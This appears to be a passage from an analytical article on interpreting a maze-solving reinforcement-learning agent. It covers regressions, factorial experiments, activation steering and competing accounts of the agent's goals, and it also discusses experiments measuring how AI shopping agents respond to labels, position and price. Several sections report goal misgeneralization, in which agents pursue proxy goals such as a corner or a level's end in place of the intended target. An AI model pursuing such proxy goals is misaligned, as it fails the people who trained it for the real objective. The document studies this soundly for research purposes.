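The group had similar success with edits to the distance between the cheese and the corner, but describes its results for the straight-line distance to the cheese as "mixed and limited". Grietzer and Turner say only that these edits are harder to produce. This may be because a new wall can lengthen a path, but the straight-line distance changes only if the cheese or the decision square moves. If the cheese moves, it has to stay the same distance from the corner, and very few squares are at that distance. For example, a maze has at most four squares exactly 10 squares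 from its top-right corner: 10 to the left, 10 down, 8 left and 6 down, or 6 left and 8 down. The editor then has to reroute the corridors so that the path to the cheese is as long as before and the fork stays in the same place. The result is nearly a new maze, so a change in the agent's behaviour has many possible explanations.

### The first move and the final outcome

When Grietzer and Turner edited mazes, they measured the probability of the first step towards the cheese, whereas their regressions predicted whether the mouse got there. The first-step probability avoids a problem with the success rate, which can fall when the path is longer even if the choice at the fork stays the same, because the mouse has more chances to wander off.

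The network outputs this probability directly, so it also has no sampling noise. An analyst can use the log-odds of the two branches, ln π(towards cheese) − ln π(towards corner), which ignores any probability the network assigns to standing still or going back. The measure misses later changes of direction, so a mouse that steps towards the cheese and then usually turns round would count as choosing the cheese.

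Elsewhere in their study, Mini and colleagues use a measure that covers the whole route. They multiply the probabilities of all the correct actions and take the root that corresponds to the number of steps:

(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n).

If every step has probability 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.98 for a path of any length. But on a long path, the mean can hide a single unlikely step. If the first step has probability 0.30 and each later step has 0.98, the mean is 0.87 for 10 steps and 0.94 for 30, so the longer path scores higher even though its first step is just as unlikely. The probability of the first step is a better measure of the agent's choice at the fork.

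### Varying features independently

Editing levels by hand takes time and covers few cases. An analyst who controls the level generator can instead generate thousands of levels in which the features are uncorrelated. In a factorial design, she chooses a few values for each feature and generates the same number of levels for each combination.

In the coin game, suppose the path to the coin is either 14 or 20 steps long, and the coin is either 4 or 10 squares away in a straight line. She builds 500 levels for each of the four combinations and varies everything else at random in the same way across all four. The table gives invented figures for the average log-odds of stepping towards the coin at the fork.

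| | Coin 4 squares away | Coin 10 squares away |
|---|---|---|
| 14-step path | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20-step path | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Adding six steps to the path lowers the log-odds by 1.6 when the coin is 4 squares away in a straight line and by 1.2 when it is 10 squares away, or 1.4 on average. Increasing the straight-line distance from 4 to 10 squares lowers them by 0.6 when the path is short and by 0.2 when it is long, or 0.4 on average. Each effect is larger when the other distance is short, so the two distances interact. The analyst can see this interaction in the table without having suspected it.

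In randomly generated levels, the two distances are usually both short or both long. Suppose both are short in 45% of levels, both are long in another 45%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 5%. Comparing short-path levels with long-path ones then gives a difference of 1.72 instead of 1.4. The same comparison for straight-line distance gives 1.52, nearly four times its real effect of 0.4. A regression with both features would recover 1.4 and 0.4 in this simple case, but it could only separate the two effects using the 10% of levels where one distance is short and the other is long.

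The number of combinations in a full factorial design doubles with each two-valued feature, so eleven such features, the number considered in the maze study, would need 2,048 combinations. The usual solution is to draw each feature's value independently at random for every level. The features are then uncorrelated apart from chance, and a regression can estimate all the average effects at once.

Market researchers have long used such designs on people, in a method called conjoint analysis. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains that the method treats a product as a bundle of attributes, each of which adds a "part-worth" to its appeal, and assumes that the consumer picks the product with the highest sum. In the early version, people rated complete product descriptions. In the later choice-based version, they pick one of several products, which is closer to real shopping. The researcher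 decides which attributes go together, so price need not rise with quality as it does in a shop.

### A choice experiment on shopping agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) applied this method to three commercial AI agents: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are language models that can also read images. Unlike the maze agent, they did not learn their behaviour from the rewards of a single game. But the experiment needs only an agent's choices, so it would work the same way for either kind.

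Allouah and colleagues showed each model a screenshot of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four, and told it to buy one for a typical person with no particular requirements. They used eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 pages for each. On every page they shuffled the products' positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and multiplied each price by a random factor that fell between about 0.74 and 1.35 two-thirds of the time. They also varied the ratings and the number of reviews.

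They then fitted a conditional logit, in which each product j gets a weighted sum U(j) of its features and the probability that the model buys it is

P(j) = e^(U(j)) / Σ e^(U(k)),

where the sum runs over the eight products. The softmax regression described earlier has separate coefficients for each action. Here, one set of coefficients applies to all the products, and only their features differ. Each product also has its own constant, to account for its brand, picture and other properties that stayed the same. The table shows some of the coefficients.

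| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of the page | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Average rating (per star) | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

If GPT-4.1 buys a product 10% of the time, a rating 0.1 stars higher multiplies the odds of purchase by e^0.83, or 2.29, and raises the probability to 20.3%. In a real shop, a product may have an "Overall Pick" label because it sells well. Here the labels and positions were assigned at random, so a product's popularity cannot explain their coefficients.

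Raw logistic coefficients are risky to compare between agents, so Allouah and colleagues also convert the effects into prices. A seller can raise the price by a factor of

e^(−βΔ / β_price)

without losing appeal, where β is the feature's coefficient and Δ is the improvement in the feature. An extra 0.1 stars is worth a price increase of 35% with Claude Sonnet 4, 67% with GPT-4.1 and 28% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures belong to particular versions of the models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top row.

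Even coefficients estimated from a randomised experiment describe average effects in the situations tested. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed the models eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. The price coefficient for GPT-4.1 implies that it would choose the cheaper listing about 12.7% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 chose it 90.7% of the time. A tiny discount has little influence when the listings differ in many ways, but it nearly always decides the choice when they are otherwise identical. The fitted model has no interaction term that could represent this.

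Another way to remove correlation is to match the options. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language-model agents 50 pairs of products and ten persuasive messages, such as "This product is a best seller!". Each agent saw every pair with each message on the first product, on the second and on neither, which makes 1,500 combinations. Thirty people covered the same combinations by making 50 decisions each. The agents then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and then with pairs that had equal prices as well. Matching prices ensures that a price difference cannot explain the choice, but it also prevents the experiment from measuring the effect of price.

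The way an experimenter measures choices can hide differences in how an agent responds. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found six cases in which language-model shoppers chose the product with an added sales message at least 95% of the time, so the messages looked equally strong. The researchers then raised that product's price until the shoppers chose it only half the time, which took increases ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%. They also alternated which product came first, since many models favour the first option. But under this alternation, a model that always picks the first option chooses each product exactly half the time and looks indifferent, so the experimenter has to check the results for each order separately. With the maze agent, an analyst can more easily compare strong responses by using log-odds, which clearly separate a probability of 0.99 from one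 of 0.999.

### Features that cannot change alone

Some features can't be changed without changing others. In chess, a queen is pinned when leaving its line would expose its own king to attack. To remove the pin, an analyst can move the king, move or remove the attacking piece, or put another piece in between. Each of these also changes king safety, material or the moves available to other pieces. The best she can do is try several of them in many positions. If the network's evaluation rises by a similar amount whichever way she removes the pin, the pin itself is the most likely cause. Tang and colleagues' method of estimating piece values by taking a piece off the board has the same weakness, because removing a piece also opens lines for the others.

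The maze features are linked in this way too. The path from the cheese to the corner runs through the decision square, so no edit can change just one of the three path distances between these squares. The path to a coin also can't be shorter than the straight-line distance, so an 8-step path can't reach a coin 10 squares away.

Other combinations are possible but unfamiliar to the agent. The maze generator follows strict rules about where walls and corridors can be, and a hand-drawn maze may break them. If the agent then turns away from the cheese, the maze's odd appearance might be the reason. As a control, the analyst can make an equally unusual change in a part of the maze that affects none of the distances. If the agent's choice at the fork stays the same, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation.

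Allouah and colleagues handled the same problem by making changes large enough to affect choices but small enough to keep the products plausible. An analyst could also search ordinary generated mazes for pairs that agree on every measured feature except one. This keeps the mazes realistic, but it loses part of the advantage of an intervention because the pairs may differ in properties that she didn't measure. Strange mazes can be informative if she wants to know how the network computes its choice, but an effect that appears only in strange mazes is of little interest if she wants to predict the network's behaviour in normal use.

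### Changing the network instead of the maze

With a neural network, one can also intervene on the internal activations. Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the maze network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. By inspecting pictures of the channels, they found eleven whose high values move with the cheese.

They then used resampling to test whether the network uses these channels. They ran the network on one maze, copied the values of the eleven channels, and inserted them while the network processed another maze. If the channels matter only because they encode the location of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change the agent's choice. In 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40%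 of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they were the same.

The difference of 29 percentage points is good evidence that the cheese's location influences the agent through these channels. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information. The 40% is hard to judge by itself, because a new cheese location doesn't always require a different first step, and other parts of the network still contain the original location.

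A second test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and included eleven randomly chosen channels for comparison.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese is in a random place than when it is in the same place. But even when it is in the same place, they have a larger effect than the random channels. Mini and colleagues concede that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese, and suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on the output. The small average effects are less worrying than they look, because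 most squares in a maze are not forks, and on those squares the cheese may have little effect on the next step.

They could also steer the mouse by choosing a place in the grid and setting a single activation there, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average path probability (the n-th root measure described above) was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

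These experiments show that the network represents the cheese's location and acts on it, but they provide less evidence about which distances matter. Mini and colleagues report that steering becomes less effective as the target gets farther from the route to the corner. Measured in steps, that distance is the path distance between the decision square and the target, so the result agrees with the regression and the edited mazes. However, they did not hold the straight-line distance fixed, and the unmodified network also gives lower probabilities to paths that lead that far off the route.

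### Dividing credit among correlated features

When an experiment is impossible, analysts often try to divide the credit for a model's accuracy among its features. Dominance analysis compares two features by adding each separately to every possible set of the other features. One dominates the other if it improves the model more every time. The SILVER method applied Shapley values to an agent's output. They can also divide a model's accuracy, by averaging each feature's gain over every order in which the features can be added.

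The published accuracies of the maze models are enough for both calculations. The table shows how many percentage points each distance to the cheese adds.

| Already in the model | Adding path distance | Adding straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Cheese-to-corner distance | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Straight-line distance adds more than path distance in both rows. The Shapley values divide the total gain of 11.0 points over the base rate into 6.15 for the cheese-to-corner distance, 2.65 for the straight-line distance to the cheese and 2.20 for the path distance. They rank straight-line distance above path distance, although the experimental evidence is much stronger for path distance. The gaps are small and could easily reverse in another batch of mazes.

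More data would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent responds only to path distance, which explains 25% of the variance in its choices. Suppose also that straight-line distance has a correlation of 0.886 with path distance. Straight-line distance then explains 19.6% of the variance on its own, but adds nothing once path distance is in the model. Its Shapley value is the average of 19.6 and 0, or 9.8 points, so it gets 39% of the credit even though the agent ignores it. The calculation divides the predictive information fairly between two features that largely share it. This is useful for choosing what to measure, but it doesn't show what the agent responds to.

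Shapley values for a model's output depend on how the analyst fills in the features not yet revealed. If she draws them from cases that resemble the revealed values, a feature that the model ignores still gets credit for what it indicates about the other features. If she draws them independently, an ignored feature gets no credit, but she has to run the model on impossible combinations, such as an 8-step path to a coin 10 squares away. Even then, the result describes the fitted model. To get the same information about the agent, she would have to run the factorial experiment, building a level for each possible combination and recording what the agent does.

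## Do the coefficients show what goals the agent has?

Coefficients can rule out some descriptions of an agent's goals but cannot identify the correct one. In the maze study, they are evidence against the hypothesis that the mouse assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and simply prefers to get there sooner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it follows. However, a more complex single goal would produce much the same coefficients, and no published experiment seems to have compared the two explanations.

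### Two fixed rewards and a discount

An agent that maximised discounted reward would care about path distance and ignore straight-line distance. To make this precise, suppose that the cheese is worth V_cheese to the mouse and the corner V_corner. From the decision square, the cheese is m steps away and the corner k steps away. With a discount factor γ, the mouse compares

V_cheese·γ^m with V_corner·γ^k.

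The choice is partly random, so suppose also that the odds of heading for the cheese equal the ratio of these two amounts raised to the power β. A larger β means that the mouse picks the better option more reliably. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds(cheese) = β ln(V_cheese / V_corner) − βλm + βλk,

where λ = −ln γ is a positive number.

We know the signs of this logistic regression's coefficients in advance. The number of steps to the cheese has a negative coefficient, the number of steps to the corner has a positive one of the same size, and every straight-line distance has a coefficient of zero. A different assumption about the randomness could change the shape of these relationships, but a longer path to the cheese would still make the agent less likely to go there, and a longer path to the corner would make it more likely to choose the cheese.

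The simplest model therefore predicts the positive coefficient on the decision square's distance to the corner, which surprised the group in March 2023. The prediction of equal sizes can also be tested on the four-feature model of April. If the group standardised its features, that model's path coefficients (−1.211 and +1.099) fit the prediction when path distances from the cheese to the corner vary about 1.8 times as much as those from the decision square to the cheese. This ratio can be checked in the published data.

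The model predicts a coefficient of zero for the strongest feature, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, but the coefficient is clearly negative in every published model that includes it. The three-feature model leaves out the number of steps to the corner, but this can't explain the negative coefficient, because the omission should push it upwards. When the cheese is far from the corner, the decision square will usually be far from it too, which should favour the cheese. In the two mazes from March, the mouse also skipped the nearer cheese, which should have been the better choice unless the corner was also much closer.

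Under the simple model, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese should also have a coefficient of zero. Mini and colleagues stressed this feature in March when they argued that the mouse does not behave like a "classic" reward maximiser. The evidence for this feature is weak, but the case against the simple model can rest on the distance from the cheese to the corner instead.

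### Several drives

Grietzer and Turner prefer to describe the network as a coalition of "shards". A shard is an influence on decisions that training has strengthened and that is more active in some situations than in others. During training, the mouse earned its reward by moving towards cheese that was close to the corner and, at the moments that mattered, usually close to the mouse. On their reading, the network generalised both conditions by degree, so the drive towards the cheese gets stronger as the situation looks more like those in which the mouse found cheese in training. This drive competes with a separate one towards the top right.

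This explains why the cheese's distance from the corner matters even though it adds no steps to the journey. It also explains why more than one kind of distance could matter, since a network may learn several regularities that occurred together in training.

Experiments on the network's activations give this reading some support. Mini and colleagues recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and called this difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it at the decision squares of 100 mazes greatly reduced the mouse's probability of stepping towards the cheese. They built a similar vector from a maze edited to have a reachable square farther up in the top right, and adding it drew the mouse towards the top right. Applying both changes together produced both effects.

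The two tendencies therefore seem partly separable. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken its attraction to the corner, so neither vector can be used to both strengthen and weaken a drive. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which would also change the behaviour of a mouse with a single goal.

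A commenter on the March post pointed out that the cheese could be anywhere in the 5×5 region during training, so going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward. The commenter argued that if training selected only goals that maximise reward, it should not have produced a mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. Another reader doubted that anyone holds such an extreme view, because it would predict a network that memorises its training mazes. The commenter also overlooked a single goal that would have worked well in training, which is to head for the top right and then look for cheese nearby.

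The shard reading's main weakness is that it makes few firm predictions. It led the group to expect a negative coefficient on the decision square's distance to the corner, but the drive towards the corner should also fade with distance, which would favour the cheese. Unless someone specifies how quickly each drive fades, the reading is compatible with a positive or a negative coefficient.

### A single goal that fits as well

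Grietzer and Turner themselves suggest a rival explanation. In it, the mouse receives some value on every turn, and more the closer it is to the top right. Sharing a square with the cheese adds a constant amount. The mouse also discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

They don't work out what this implies, but a rough calculation is possible. Let d be the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, f(d) the value per turn of being that far from the corner, and C the bonus for being on the cheese. A mouse that expects to stay wherever it ends up compares

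γ^m·[C + f(d)] with γ^k·f(0),

ignoring the smaller amounts it collects on the way. Suppose that f(d) = 1/(1 + d), C = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, with the cheese 5 steps from the fork and the corner 15. The corner is then worth 0.46. Cheese two squares from the corner in a straight line is worth 0.64, so the mouse goes to it, but cheese 14 squares from the corner is worth only 0.44, so the mouse leaves it. No step count has changed.

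The table compares the predicted signs, with the other features held fixed. For the shard reading it gives the signs that the group expected.

| Feature | Two fixed rewards | Rival single goal | Shards | Fitted sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, path | − | − | − | − |
| Decision square to corner | + | + | − | + |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 0 | − | − | − |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 0 | 0 | − | −, weakly supported |

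The rival hypothesis correctly predicts every well-supported sign, but it has problems. In some mazes the mouse stops well short of the corner, although a far-sighted mouse with this goal would keep going. The f(d) used here also concentrates most of the effect of distance near the corner. Moving the cheese from 1 to 10 squares away lowers its value by 41%, while moving it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only 7%. A single coefficient can't show whether the mouse's behaviour follows that curve.

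Grietzer and Turner are "somewhat skeptical" that such models will pass a numerical test, but say the models should be tested fairly. They also argue that a utility function good enough to predict the mouse would have to combine several distances in odd ways, and that shards would describe the same behaviour more naturally. This is a reasonable argument about which description is more useful, but it doesn't show that the network contains competing drives.

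### What one square per maze cannot show

Grietzer and Turner also tentatively suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves. The model with two fixed rewards doesn't allow this. Each step from the fork towards the cheese brings the cheese one step closer and, because the maze has no loops, puts the corner one step farther away, so the log-odds of continuing to the cheese rise by 2βλ. A mouse that prefers the cheese at the fork should prefer it more strongly at every later square. If it tended to turn back instead, no pair of fixed rewards could explain its behaviour.

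The regressions can't test this because they describe each maze from a single decision square. Grietzer and Turner point out that a mouse with shifting priorities and a mouse with one constant but peculiar goal could make the same choice at all of those squares. They recommend looking at the action probabilities everywhere in a maze. The March post includes a map of these probabilities in which the mouse heads for the top right from three squares north of the cheese. This would be evidence of shifting priorities only if the same mouse headed for the cheese from farther away.

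Grietzer and Turner put off strong conclusions until researchers understand the network's mechanism better, because their statistics are not rigorous. They also think no reasonable utility function describes this agent perfectly, so they take the dispute to be about which description approximates it best.

### Would a better agent simply find the cheese?

One reader of the April post objected that the network may be too weak to tell us much about more capable agents. The reader predicted that as performance improves, "it tries to reach the cheese" will become both the simplest and the most accurate description. The effects of distance can appear only while the mouse often misses the cheese, a condition the reader considered narrow and artificial.

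A member of the group replied that the network is strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Networks that Mini retrained behaved similarly. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes went to the corner instead, although a region of that size covers the whole of many mazes.

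The reader had predicted that this 15×15 network would find the cheese more than 95% of the time. The reply called this a "nice prediction" and pointed to an existing graph in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The graph shows that performance in unrestricted mazes improves as the training region grows, but that the network keeps using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region is quite large. This partly supports both sides, since wider training does produce something close to a cheese-finder, but exceptions persist at larger training regions than one might expect.

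The reader also thought that small changes to the training mazes would be enough, such as putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner in some of them. The group's member disagreed about many such changes, but accepted that spreading 25 possible cheese locations across the maze might work. The closest published test used CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on such levels ran to the end and generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

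*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why good performance in training is not enough. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the best possible return. An algorithm that stops within 1% of the optimum may therefore produce such a mouse. In experiments, standard training on randomly drawn mazes produced corner-seeking agents. Training methods that select mazes with high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best possible return, produced them less often but did not eliminate them. Better training will make an agent find the cheese more reliably if it includes enough mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, but raising the agent's score on the old mazes may help little.

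The two sides also discussed DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy. The reader offered an even bet that it would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and put the chance of more than 99% at about one in five. The group's member would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. Nobody seems to have run the experiment. *Learning Spatial and Temporal Hierarchies* (2023) used DreamerV3 as a baseline in a different maze, where the agent had to find a white tile among several rooms. DreamerV3 did poorly with room layouts and tile positions it had not met in training. This slightly supports the sceptical side, although failing to find a tile is different from competently going to the wrong place.

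If a future agent reached the cheese every time, a regression on its successes could not distinguish a single goal from a set of drives that always agree.

### Goals that predict the same choices

Even if the model with two fixed rewards were correct, its coefficients would not determine the mouse's values. Suppose a fit gave an intercept of 1.8 and coefficients of −0.09 per step to the cheese and +0.09 per step to the corner. The mouse would then walk 20 extra steps (1.8 / 0.09) for the cheese before becoming indifferent, but mice with very different values would do the same.

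| | Discount factor γ | V_cheese / V_corner | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient mouse | 0.95 | 2.79 | 1.75 |
| Patient mouse | 0.999 | 1.02 | 90 |

The impatient mouse values the cheese almost three times as much as the corner. The patient mouse, which has the discount factor that Langosco and colleagues used in training, values them almost equally but responds to tiny differences in value. The two mice are equally likely to go to the cheese in every maze, so an observer could not distinguish them by their choices between destinations at different distances.

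The data also can't separate what the mouse wants from what it notices. If the network recognises cheese less reliably outside the region where it found cheese in training, then V_cheese in the formula is a value multiplied by a probability of recognition. A reader of the March post similarly asked why the group called the cheese-tracking channels part of a motivation and not a belief about where the cheese is. The group replied that by "motivation" it meant the computations that attract the mouse to a place. That definition is adequate for steering the mouse, but the difference between wanting and noticing matters for prediction, because making the cheese easier to see should help a mouse that overlooks it much more than one that doesn't want it.

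A new situation can sometimes separate goals that training did not. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In training, "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" had implied the same behaviour, so a regression on the training mazes could not have told them apart. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats this kind of test in 5×5 mazes without dead ends and examines both preference and capability. Capability matters because reaching an object is poor evidence of a goal unless the agent gets there efficiently. An agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, but it takes 96 steps on average, while a trained agent takes 4.

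An agent may not have a single goal. In CoinRun, the network's value output was highest when the agent stood just in front of the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The agent's goal would therefore appear to be standing at the wall in a regression on the value output, but moving right in a regression on its actions.

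Langosco and colleagues also write the inference from behaviour to goals as a formula:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal).

If two goals make the recorded behaviour equally likely, the data don't change their relative plausibility. Any preference between them must come from the prior P(goal), such as a belief that networks tend to learn simple goals. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior is hard to define. The dispute over the maze agent is partly about this prior, since Grietzer and Turner object to the utility functions mainly because they seem contrived. The signs of the fitted coefficients make the two-reward description much less likely. To choose between shards and the rival goal, an analyst would need mazes in which they predict different behaviour, such as ones where the cheese moves from 10 to 20 squares from the corner while every step count stays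 the same.
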